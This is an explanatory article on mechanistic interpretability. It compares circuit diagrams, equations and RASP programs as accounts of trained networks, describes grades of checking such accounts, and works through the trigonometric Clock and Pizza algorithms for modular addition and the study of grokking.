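# Equations and Programs as Descriptions of Algorithms Found in Trained Neural Networks

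## What does it mean to write a network's mechanism as an equation or a program?

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called weights, are set by training. The people who train it choose its architecture and training examples but not the individual weights, and a list of the weights does not show how the network gets from a question to an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find a network's mechanism, the steps by which its weights turn an input into an output. Researchers who think they have found a mechanism often publish it as a circuit diagram, a graph whose nodes are parts of the network and whose arrows show which parts affect which. They can also write an equation account, which gives the network's internal values and output as formulas, or a program account, which gives the steps as code or pseudocode.

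*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the practice in its present form to the "Circuits" research programme, which Olah and colleagues set out in 2020 after several years of work on what vision networks detect in images. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) applied the approach to transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, largely using equations. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Researchers were already turning recurrent networks into symbolic machines in the 1990s by extracting finite-state automata from them, and Weiss and colleagues name the automaton view of those networks as their inspiration.

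### The parts of a transformer

Before a transformer processes a text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The cuts can look arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Ralph", which may be a single token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one. The embedding is a table that assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). Many models add a second vector for the token's position.

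Each position in the text has its own vector, called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding and has each layer's output added to it. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can isolate what one part of the network contributed and write a formula for that part alone.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, `W_V`, to get a "value". At each position it then takes a weighted average of the values, multiplies the result by a second matrix, `W_O`, and adds the product to the residual stream. To compute the weights, the head multiplies each position's vector by two more matrices to get a query and a key. The dot product of one position's query with another's key is a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. In GPT-type models, a position can draw only on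 itself and earlier positions.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a layer of neurons that works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinearity, and multiplies by another matrix. A common nonlinearity is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Without a nonlinearity, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, but including one makes the layer much harder to describe. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis and called this a major weakness of their work, since MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

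Finally, another matrix, called the unembedding, turns the vector at a position into logits, which are scores for each possible output. The output with the highest logit is the network's answer. Most transformers also rescale the residual stream between parts, a step called layer normalisation. Descriptions that use equations usually omit this step, on the grounds that neighbouring matrices can absorb most of it.

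### Function, algorithm and weights

A network's function is the relation between its inputs and outputs, and its algorithm is the series of steps that leads from one to the other. In addition modulo 113, for example, one adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113. A table listing the answer for each of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs fully specifies this function but leaves the algorithm open. A network might store the table row by row, or it might compute the sum with sines and cosines, as *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found in small transformers.

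Different weights can carry out the same algorithm. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that touches it, without changing the network's behavior. The network would still carry out the same steps, even though nearly every number in it would be different.

A description can get a network's function right but part of its algorithm wrong, as an experiment by Weiss and colleagues shows. They wrote a RASP program that reverses a sequence. The program needs the sequence's length to find the opposite end, and it computes the length by spreading attention evenly over all positions. In a sequence of five tokens, for example, the first position receives one fifth of the attention, and the reciprocal of one fifth is five. They then trained a transformer of matching size on the same task, and it reached 99.99% accuracy. Its second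 layer matched the program on visual inspection, but the head in its first layer favoured the last position instead of spreading attention evenly, so the network apparently found the length in some other way.

Researchers who study the same network can also disagree about its algorithm. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites a case in which two teams published contradictory mechanisms for the same model on the same task, though both looked valid.

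### One attention head, described three ways

Consider a head that copies the preceding token. As a circuit diagram it is a short chain of arrows:

```
token at position i-1  -->  attention head  -->  residual stream at position i
```

As a formula, with `x_j` for the vector at position `j` and `A_ij` for the weight that position `i` gives to position `j`, it is:

```
output_i = W_O · W_V · (sum over j of A_ij · x_j)
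A_ij = 1 if j = i-1, and 0 otherwise
therefore  output_i = W_O · W_V · x_(i-1)
```

And as a RASP program it is two lines:

```
previous = select(indices, indices - 1, ==)
copied   = aggregate(previous, tokens)
```

Here `select` compares all pairs of positions and marks, for each position, the one just before it. `aggregate` then averages the values marked for each position. In an example from *Tracr* (2023), which presents a compiler from RASP to transformer weights, a position with the values 10 and 20 marked gets 15, and a position with nothing marked gets 0. When only one value is marked, as in the copying program, RASP returns it unchanged. The program therefore returns 0, h, e on the input "hey".

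The diagram shows that one position affects the next through this head, but not what that effect is. The same arrows would fit a head that deleted information, or one that copied only a word's gender and number, a kind that Elhage and colleagues report seeing in somewhat larger models. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) adds that circuits usually hold only for particular input lengths and templates, so a reader cannot derive from them a procedure that works for inputs of every length.

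The formula specifies the content that arrives, which is the preceding position's vector multiplied by a fixed matrix. Whether that matrix copies depends on its entries. Elhage and colleagues tried to settle this with a summary statistic, the share of positive eigenvalues (roughly, whether groups of tokens raise their own logits), but conceded that it was not conclusive. The formula also takes the attention pattern as given. How a head can single out the preceding position depends on the queries and keys. If the position vectors consist of sine waves, a shift by one position is a rotation, which the query and key matrices can supply.

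The program covers every position and every length, and a computer can run it. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) defines the core operations of a RASP dialect in a few dozen lines of ordinary Python, where `select` is a pair of nested loops. The program leaves out `W_V` and `W_O`, and it doesn't specify where in the residual stream the copy ends up. It also treats attention as all or nothing, whereas softmax never gives a weight of exactly 1 when there is more than one position to choose from. With ten visible positions, a preceding token that outscores the other nine by 5 gets 94% of the weight, and one that outscores them by 10 gets 99.96%. At the first position, the program selects nothing and returns its default, 0, but the head's weights must sum to 1, so the head puts all of its weight on the first token itself.

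Heads in trained networks are even less tidy. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the previous-token head attended mainly to the preceding token, but also, to a lesser extent, to the current token and the one two back.

One could repair each description until it was exact, but the result would be of little use to a reader. Elhage and colleagues rewrote a one-layer transformer without MLPs as an exact sum of terms, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single matrix in that sum has some 2.5 billion entries. Huang and colleagues prove that any transformer built like GPT-2 has an exact equivalent program in their dialect of RASP, provided that a linear step can stand in for layer normalisation, but the program's size grows exponentially with the network's. A description is therefore valuable for being short, not merely for being an equation or a program. A short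 description leaves something out, so it needs checking.

### Four grades of checking

A researcher can check a description against a network in four ways, from weakest to strongest: fit a formula to measured values, run the description and compare outputs, intervene inside the network, or prove a bound. For example, suppose the copying head gives 0.8 of its attention to the preceding token, 0.15 to the current token and 0.05 to the token two back. These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern that Elhage and colleagues observed.

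#### Fitting a formula

Researchers record values inside the network over many inputs and measure how well a formula reproduces them. The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of the variance of the formula's errors to the variance of the values. If the values have a variance of 4 and the errors have a variance of 0.2, the fraction is 95%. Nanda and colleagues report that a formula with five fitted coefficients explains 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million logits from their modular-addition network.

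Variance explained is based on squared errors, so small departures from a formula barely lower it. If the vectors at different positions vary independently and to the same degree, a formula containing only the preceding token explains 96% of the variance in the copying head's output, even though a fifth of the attention goes to other positions. A good fit also doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the fitted value.

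#### Running the description

A program has to produce a definite answer for every input, with no coefficients to adjust afterwards. Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program gives the same answer as the network, so agreement on 940 of 1,000 inputs is a match accuracy of 94%. Huang and colleagues count an input as a match only if the answers agree at every position that counted in training. Under that rule, the two-line copying program would score zero against a real copying head if the first position counted, and might score 100% if it did not.

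Outputs alone cannot establish faithfulness, which is how far a description matches what the network computes internally. Suppose that a program agrees with a network on all 1,000 test inputs, but overwriting the head to which the program gives a central role changes none of the network's answers. Match accuracy is 100%, yet the program's account of that head is in serious doubt. The sequence-reversing transformer is a real but milder example of this gap between matching outputs and faithfulness. Huang and colleagues call a program "causally faithful" once its match accuracy reaches 90%. The phrase is partly justified, because they obtain their programs by cutting parts out of the network and testing what remains. The same score would be weaker evidence of faithfulness for a program written from scratch.

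#### Intervening inside the network

An ablation removes or overwrites part of the computation to see what changes. Elhage and colleagues describe the simplest kind, which multiplies a part's output by zero. If a description is correct, removing the parts it is based on should ruin performance, and removing everything else should not. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the few frequencies that their trigonometric account relies on, and it improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies.

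Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use an example from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet to explain what an intervention adds to a correlation. A certain pattern of activity appears in the model when a text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. From the correlation alone, the pattern could have been a by-product with no effect on the output. But when researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, which shows that the pattern does affect the output.

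Interventions can also mislead. Barez and colleagues mention the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate for a part that a researcher has removed. So if removing a part has no visible effect, that is weak evidence that the part did nothing.

#### Proving a bound

A proof covers every input in a stated range, while a fit, a comparison of outputs or an ablation rests only on the inputs tried. Suppose that the copying head's scores depend only on position, and that no text is longer than 100 tokens. There are then 5,050 scores to compute. If the preceding position outscores every other visible position by at least 10, it gets at least 99.5% of the weight from the second token on. This holds for every text within the length limit, with any vocabulary, though it would be impossible to test all those texts one by one.

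A compact proof is a proof about a network's accuracy that takes less computation than testing every input. To turn the inequality into a guarantee about the network's answers, the proof has to carry it through the remaining layers to the logits. Each inequality along the way loses some precision, and the losses can add up to a vacuous bound, one that is true but too weak to be informative, such as "accuracy is at least 0%".

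For a very small task, testing every input proves how accurate a network is. Running the modular-addition network on all 12,769 pairs establishes its accuracy exactly and requires no understanding of how it works. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) criticizes an earlier analysis that described an MLP by listing its result on every input. It objects that this method is not feasible for larger inputs and that the description is no shorter than the MLP itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who compare four interpretability methods by standards from the philosophy of science, single out compact proofs as a promising approach.

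## How was modular addition written as trigonometric identities, and how was that checked?

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, then wrote its mechanism as a few trigonometric formulas. The task has since become a standard test case for research on small networks, and most later accounts of it start from these formulas.

### The network and its training

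The network receives three tokens, `a b =`, where `a` and `b` are whole numbers from 0 to 112, and gives its answer at the position of the equals sign. It has a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, and an MLP with 512 ReLU neurons. It has no layer normalisation, so the analysis did not have to account for it.

The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They trained it for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, to lower the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of -ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. A network that guessed uniformly among the 113 possible answers would have a loss of ln(113), or about 4.73. After training, the network's loss on the test pairs was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which means that it gave wrong answers a combined probability of about a quarter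 of a millionth on average. The researchers also used weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, so weights stay large only where that lowers the loss.

### Adding numbers as angles

The algorithm places each number on a circle. At frequency `k`, the number `a` has the angle `w_k · a`, where `w_k = 2πk/113`. Consecutive numbers are 1/113 of a turn apart at `k = 1`, and 14/113 of a turn apart at `k = 14`. Adding 113 to a number adds `k` full turns, which leaves its position unchanged, so the algorithm doesn't need a separate step to take the remainder. Later papers call this the "Clock" algorithm to distinguish it from other mechanisms for the same task.

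First, the embedding turns each input into the coordinates of its point on the circle, `cos(w_k a)` and `sin(w_k a)` for `a`, and likewise for `b`. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two points into one whose angle is the sum. With α for `w_k a` and β for `w_k b`, so that α + β is `w_k(a+b)`, its coordinates are:

```
cos(α + β) = cos α cos β - sin α sin β
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β
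```

These are the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry. They can be derived by rotating the plane by β, which takes the point (1, 0) to (cos β, sin β) and the point (0, 1) to (-sin β, cos β). The point for `a` is cos α times (1, 0) plus sin α times (0, 1), so it moves to (cos α cos β - sin α sin β, cos α sin β + sin α cos β). The rotation also takes it from angle α to angle α + β, so these coordinates equal cos(α + β) and sin(α + β).

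Next, the network compares the sum with every possible answer `c`:

```
cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = cos(w_k(a+b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b)) sin(w_k c)
```

This value is 1 when `c` is the right answer. Because 113 is prime, it is below 1 for every other `c`. Finally, the network adds up these values over a few key frequencies, each with its own weight:

```
logit(c) = sum over k of α_k · cos(w_k(a+b-c))
```

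In the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed most closely, the key frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The angle addition is the difficult step for a network because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, which a fixed matrix cannot do. In the comparison with `c`, `cos(w_k c)` and `sin(w_k c)` are constants that a single matrix can store.

Take `a = 50` and `b = 80`. Their sum is 130, so the answer is 17. At frequency 14, the number 50 sits at 700/113 turns, which is the same position as 22/113 of a turn, or 70.1°. The number 80 sits at 1,120/113 turns, the same position as 103/113 of a turn, or 328.1°. The identities give:

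```
cos = 0.3406 × 0.8494 - 0.9402 × (-0.5278) = 0.786
sin = 0.9402 × 0.8494 + 0.3406 × (-0.5278) = 0.619
```

This is the point at 12/113 of a turn, which is also the point for 17, since 14 × 17 = 238, or two full turns (2 × 113) plus 12.

### Why one frequency is not enough

With frequency 14 alone, 17 would narrowly have the highest score, because 25 is only 1/113 of a turn away on that circle and scores 0.998. Every frequency has this problem. Each one places the numbers in a different order on the same 113 points of the circle, so some number is always next to the right answer.

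But the neighbours differ between frequencies. At frequency 35, the number 25 is almost opposite 17 and scores -0.990. The table gives `cos(w_k(a+b-c))` for four candidates, with the five key frequencies weighted equally.

| Candidate `c` | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.712 | -0.367 | -0.651 | -0.692 | -0.969 | -1.97 |
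| 25 | 0.998 | -0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | -0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | -0.651 | 2.59 |

Of the 112 wrong answers, 33 and 1 come closest, with 2.59 each. The right answer therefore exceeds them by 2.41, compared with 0.0015 for a single frequency. Softmax turns differences between logits into probabilities. To give the right answer a high probability with a single frequency, a network would have to scale its logits up enormously, which would take large weights, and weight decay penalizes those.

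McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved a bound in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* on how many frequencies suffice if they are chosen at random and weighted equally. For a modulus of 113, the bound implies that four frequencies give at least an even chance that every wrong answer trails the correct one by more than 0.4. The number that suffices grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks can also learn solutions with a single frequency, but these were rare and appeared only at the edge of the training settings the researchers searched.

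### Finding the formula in the weights

Nanda and colleagues offer four lines of evidence that their network uses this algorithm. The first uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a constant plus waves at 56 frequencies. A list without periodic structure would be spread over all 56. Only six frequencies had more than a negligible size in the embedding, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The logits, which depend on two inputs, had 20 significant components. These were the four products of a sine or cosine of `a` with a sine or cosine of `b` at each of the five key frequencies.

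This much regularity is unlikely to be an accident, but it shows only which waves the network uses. The second line of evidence tests whether the network also combines them as the algorithm specifies.

Multiplying the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding gives a single matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. (The residual stream also carries information past the MLP, but cutting that path did not change accuracy.) If the algorithm is right, this matrix should consist of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine over `c` for each key frequency. When the researchers rebuilt the matrix from those ten patterns alone, the part left over had less than 0.55% of the original's norm, a measure of overall size.

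Each pattern has a weighted sum of the neurons that should be a multiple of `cos(w_k(a+b))` or `sin(w_k(a+b))`. For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms were the product of the inputs' cosines, with a coefficient of 44.6, and the product of their sines, with a coefficient of -43.6. These nearly match the identity, which requires coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. A single multiple of `cos(w_14(a+b))` explained 93.2% of the variance in this weighted sum, the lowest figure of the ten. The highest was 98.2%, for the sine at frequency 52. This is good evidence that the MLP's output contains the sum of the angles, but it doesn't show how the earlier steps produced it.

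The complete formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits, which correct answers alone would not guarantee. A network could add perfectly by giving the right answer a logit of 1 and every other answer a logit of 0. All 56 frequencies would then contribute equally to its logits, and a formula with five of them would explain only 9% of the variance.

When the researchers replaced the network's logits with the formula's values, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The formula is therefore slightly better at modular addition than the network, which suggests that the unexplained 5% of the variance is mostly noise for this task. But the network does compute that 5%, so the lower loss is evidence that the formula captures the computation needed for the network's answers, not everything the network does.

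### Heads and neurons

The third line of evidence concerns individual parts, and it goes some way towards explaining where the products of sines and cosines come from. An attention head multiplies by design, because it scales each value by an attention weight, and both can depend on the input. In this network the equals sign gives itself at most 0.4% of the attention, so each head divides nearly all of its attention between `a` and `b`. The share that goes to `a` closely follows a formula with a single frequency and two fitted constants:

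```
0.5 + α (cos(w_k a) - cos(w_k b)) + β (sin(w_k a) - sin(w_k b))
```

This simple sum explains between 97.9% and 99.1% of the variance, depending on the head. Softmax yields such a simple sum because, although it is a curve, a straight line fits it well over the range of scores that occur here. When the researchers replaced softmax with that line, the test loss fell slightly, to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷.

Two of the heads multiply these weights by values that are also waves at the same frequency, which gives the products in the angle-addition identities. One head does this at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The remaining two heads have opposite attention patterns and almost identical values, so their patterns cancel out. Together they pass on both inputs at all five frequencies without multiplying them. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that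 these two heads compensate for this.

On this account, the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 have to come from the MLP. The researchers fitted each neuron's output with a degree-2 polynomial, a weighted sum of the sines and cosines of both inputs at one frequency and their pairwise products. For 433 of the 512 neurons, the polynomial explained more than 85% of the variance. The neurons also fall into groups by frequency. For example, the 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14 affect the logits almost entirely through the sine and cosine at that frequency.

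The other 79 neurons fit less well. The fits describe what the neurons output but do not derive it from their weights and the ReLU. *Modular addition without black-boxes* later tried to provide that derivation.

### Ablations

For the fourth line of evidence, the researchers replaced parts of the network with what the algorithm predicts, or removed the parts that the algorithm depends on.

| Change to the network | Test loss |
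|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the neurons' `cos(w_k(a+b))` and `sin(w_k(a+b))` terms | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten weighted sums of neurons | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten weighted sums and keep the rest | 5.27 |
| Remove all but the key frequencies from the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The most informative comparison is between the fourth and fifth rows. The network did slightly better than before when it used ten numbers per input instead of 512, but when those ten were removed it did worse than a uniform guess, which would have a loss of 4.73. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, but removing any other frequency did not.

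In these ablations, unlike most, the researchers could test every pair outside the training set because there are so few possible inputs, so the results do not depend on a lucky sample. But most of the changes apply to the MLP's output or to the logits, near the end of the calculation. They confirm that the network's answers depend on the angle sums but give little evidence about how the network computes those sums. Replacing the neurons with polynomials tests an earlier step, though the researchers had fitted each polynomial to the output of the neuron it replaced.

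### Using the equation to follow training

Nanda and colleagues wanted the formula mainly to study grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. A network that groks gets all its training examples right early on, but fails on new examples for a long time before abruptly improving on them. The modular-addition network had memorized its training pairs after about 1,400 epochs, but its test accuracy stayed low until around 10,000 epochs, when it rose to nearly 100%. The training and test losses barely changed for most of the time between.

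A progress measure is a number computed from a network's internals that changes gradually while a mechanism forms. Nanda and colleagues turned two of their ablations into progress measures and applied them to copies of the network saved during training. The restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits. It falls once the trigonometric mechanism begins to work, even if memorized answers still dominate the full network's output. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed. Memorized answers should be spread over all frequencies, so removing a few should not erase them. A rise in the excluded loss therefore indicates that the network has come to rely on the trigonometric mechanism even for pairs it had memorized.

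The two measures divide the training into three phases:

- Up to epoch 1,400, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss while the restricted loss stayed high, so the network was memorizing.
- From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary losses were flat. The network was switching to the trigonometric mechanism.
- From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the weights shrank sharply and the test loss dropped. The researchers call this phase cleanup, because weight decay was removing what remained of the memorized answers.

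Test accuracy jumped abruptly after the network had formed the mechanism. From accuracy alone, it would have seemed that the network learned the rule around epoch 10,000.

Without weight decay or some other regularization (a constraint that discourages complicated solutions), the networks did not grok. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain this by comparing the size of the weights each solution needs. A memorizing solution needs larger weights for every additional training pair, while a general rule needs weights of the same size for any number of pairs. Above some critical amount of data, the rule produces the same logits with smaller weights, so weight decay moves the network toward it. They predicted that a grokked network would go back to memorizing if they continued training it on too few examples, and it did.

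Weight size is probably not the whole explanation. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, recorded which connections mattered most in a network that had grokked, reset those connections to their initial values and trained only those. These subnetworks learned the rule with little delay, while full networks that started with equally small weights showed no such speed-up.

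The timing of the phases also varies between networks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a network without attention on addition modulo 23. They too found a memorization phase followed by two more, but the weights were still growing when the test loss dropped sharply, whereas in the transformer they had begun to shrink long before the drop.

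There is also evidence that parts of the mechanism form earlier than the restricted loss suggests. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) trained networks without attention on addition modulo 97, then replaced their weights with ideal waves of the same frequency and phase. Networks trained on data in which 30% of the answers were wrong got only 0.40% of new pairs right, but averaged 95.8% after the replacement. The replacement also substantially raised accuracy in networks that had only just finished memorizing. The restricted loss depends on the logits, so it may miss structure in the weights that does not yet affect the output.

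The two measures are hard to use for predicting grokking because they depend on details of the finished mechanism. Computing the restricted loss requires the key frequencies, which differ from one training run to the next. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers typically derive progress measures this way and apply them to earlier stages afterwards. Nanda and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest, but they say they still could not predict when a jump would occur.

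Some newer measures don't use the key frequencies. He et al. track how strongly each neuron concentrates on a single frequency, whichever it is. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) measures the share of the hidden layer's variation that depends only on `a + b`. Both still assume that the task is modular addition. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that require no analysis of the task, but reports that they are harder to interpret in terms of what the network has learned.

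It is also unclear how much this matters for larger models. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed. Even for modular addition, the formula describes the result of training but not why training produces it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not find waves just because they can represent the task. The analysis by He and colleagues gives a partial answer. In their analysis, several frequencies grow within each neuron from the start, and the one that comes to dominate usually began with a large amplitude and with its input and output waves nearly aligned.

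### The same checks on other networks

Nanda and colleagues repeated their analysis on four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each network had a different set of three or four key frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one and 40, 44 and 53 in another. The identities held about as well as before, explaining between 92.7% and 99.3% of the variance in each weighted sum of neurons. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to 6.5 or more in all four networks. The general formula therefore carries over to another network of the same design, but researchers have to measure that network's frequencies and coefficients again.

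In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of formula in networks without attention that add modulo 31. They trained some of these networks in the usual way and others with a modified procedure that gave every neuron in the first hidden layer a learning signal of the same strength. By their measure, the networks trained in the usual way effectively used about 154 of that layer's 256 neurons, and the others used about 254. A circuit diagram with neurons as nodes would look quite different for the two kinds of network, but the equations that describe them have the same form.

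In both cases, the fitted formula by itself gave the right answer for every pair outside the training set. The networks' average accuracy on those pairs was 99.8% with the usual procedure and 97.6% with the modified one. The formula therefore reproduces the networks' correct answers but does not predict their mistakes.

The formula fit less closely in other settings. Nanda and colleagues varied the modulus, the number of layers and the amount of training data, and concluded that every network trained with weight decay that learned the task used some variation of the algorithm. The formula explained more than 90% of the variance in the logits for most of the one-layer networks with weight decay, and between 84% and 92% for two-layer networks. Dropout, a form of regularization that switches off random neurons during training, produced networks whose embeddings were not concentrated on a few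 frequencies. At the lowest dropout rate reported, the formula explained less than 75% of the variance.

The formula fit worst on a one-layer network trained on 80% of all pairs. This network had only two key frequencies, 38 and 41, and its test accuracy was above 99.95%, but the formula explained just 63.9% of the variance in its logits. The rest of the variance follows some other pattern, which the list of key frequencies does not identify.

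## Can an equation that fits one network be wrong about the next?

Nanda and colleagues concluded that every network trained with weight decay that learned modular addition used some variation of the Clock algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks and found that one change to the attention layer led to a different algorithm, which they named Pizza.

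Their networks add modulo 59 and were trained on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs. Model B is an ordinary one-layer transformer with the same width, number of heads and number of neurons as the one in the previous section. Model A has constant attention, which always gives both inputs a weight of 1, so its attention layer can add the inputs but can't multiply them. Both models learned the task perfectly, and both arranged the numbers on circles in their embeddings. A circuit diagram with the embedding, attention, MLP and unembedding as its nodes would have the same arrows for both.

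### Averaging two points

Instead of multiplying sines and cosines as the Clock algorithm does, Pizza starts from the midpoint between the two inputs' points on the circle, which needs only addition. Write `m` for half the sum of the two angles and `h` for half their difference, so that the angle of `a` is `m + h` and the angle of `b` is `m - h`. Expanding both with the angle-addition identities and taking the average gives:

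```
(cos(m+h) + cos(m-h)) / 2 = cos h · cos m
(sin(m+h) + sin(m-h)) / 2 = cos h · sin m
```

The midpoint therefore lies in direction `m`, or directly opposite if `cos h` is negative, and its distance from the centre is `|cos h|`.

The network needs the whole sum of the angles, `2m`, and has to ignore the possible reversal. Absolute values do both jobs. Zhong and colleagues point out that `|cos m| - |sin m|` is close to `cos 2m`. The two curves agree at every multiple of 45° and never differ by more than 0.17. ReLU neurons can supply the absolute values, because `|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x)`. Subtracting the absolute values of the midpoint's two coordinates gives roughly `|cos h| · cos 2m`, and doing the same with the axes turned by 45° gives the matching sine. The comparison with each candidate `c` then works as it does in the Clock algorithm. For one frequency, the two formulas are:

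```
Clock:  logit(c) = cos(w_k(a+b-c))
Pizza:  logit(c) = |cos(w_k(a-b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a+b-c))
```

The extra factor is `|cos h|`, the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is 1 when `a` and `b` are equal and shrinks as they move apart on the circle.

### Where the midpoint fails

A 12-hour dial shows the weakness of this method. The midpoint of 3 and 5 lies toward 4, 0.87 of the way from the center to the rim. The midpoint of 2 and 6 lies in the same direction, but only halfway to the rim. The pair 9 and 11 also adds up to 8 on this dial, but its midpoint lies toward 10, opposite 4. All pairs that add up to 8 have midpoints on the line through 4 and 10. Every other sum has its own line, and the points closest to each line form two facing slices of the disc, hence the name Pizza.

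But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the dial, which lies on every line. The numbers 2 and 8 have the same midpoint, even though they add up to 10. All six opposite pairs share this midpoint but have different answers, so the midpoint alone can't determine the answer. The Clock algorithm handles these pairs like any others, because 30° plus 210° is 240°, the position of 8.

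With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the extra factor falls to 0.027 for the pairs that come closest. More frequencies help, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not nearly opposite on the others. When Zhong and colleagues reduced Model A's embeddings to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every pair wrong at certain values of `a - b`, as Pizza predicts. With three circles, Model A's accuracy was 91.4%, while Model B still answered every pair correctly.

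Model A also had three more circles, at twice the frequencies of the main ones. Doubling the frequency brings numbers that are nearly opposite on a main circle close together, so these extra circles work best on the pairs that the main circles confuse. Removing them lowered the finished network's accuracy only to 99.7%, so they contribute little to it. The researchers suspect that the extra circles mattered more early in training, before weight decay reduced their role.

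### Three tests

One measurable difference between the two formulas is the logit of the correct answer. When `c = a + b`, the Clock formula always gives 1, but the Pizza formula gives a value that depends on `a - b`. Zhong and colleagues computed the standard deviation of the correct logits among pairs with the same difference, averaged it over all differences, and divided it by the standard deviation among all pairs. This ratio, which they call distance irrelevance, is 0 if the difference between the inputs fully determines the correct logit.

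A second test uses gradients, which measure how a logit responds to a small change in each input's embedding. Pizza adds the embeddings first, so the same change to either one has the same effect. The Clock algorithm multiplies the inputs, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 100% when they always point in the same direction.

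| Measure | Expected for Pizza | Expected for Clock | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | Close to 100% | Clearly lower | 99.37% | 33.36% |

The researchers describe the ranges for distance irrelevance as typical, but the ranges do not follow from the formulas. Model A fits Pizza on both measures. Model B does not, but it is not a perfect Clock either. Under the Clock formula, the directions of the two gradients differ by the angle between `a` and `b`, so their similarity averages zero over all pairs, well below Model B's 33%.

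In the third test, Zhong and colleagues isolated each of Model A's three main circles in turn and measured how much of the variance in all 205,379 logits each formula explained. The Clock formula explained 75.4% to 75.6%, and the Pizza formula explained 99.2% to 99.3%.

If a network followed the Pizza formula exactly, the Clock formula would still explain about 80% of the variance in its logits, because both formulas contain the same wave in `a + b - c`. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, the Clock formula's 75% might therefore have looked like a rough but correct description. The fraction of variance explained is much more informative when there is a rival formula to compare it with. Zhong and colleagues published this comparison only for Model A, so there is no equivalent figure for the Clock formula on Model B. When they isolated Model B's circles, its correct logits did not depend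 on `a - b` but varied with `a + b`, which the Clock formula does not predict. The researchers guess that the last step, the comparison with candidates, is imprecise when only one circle remains.

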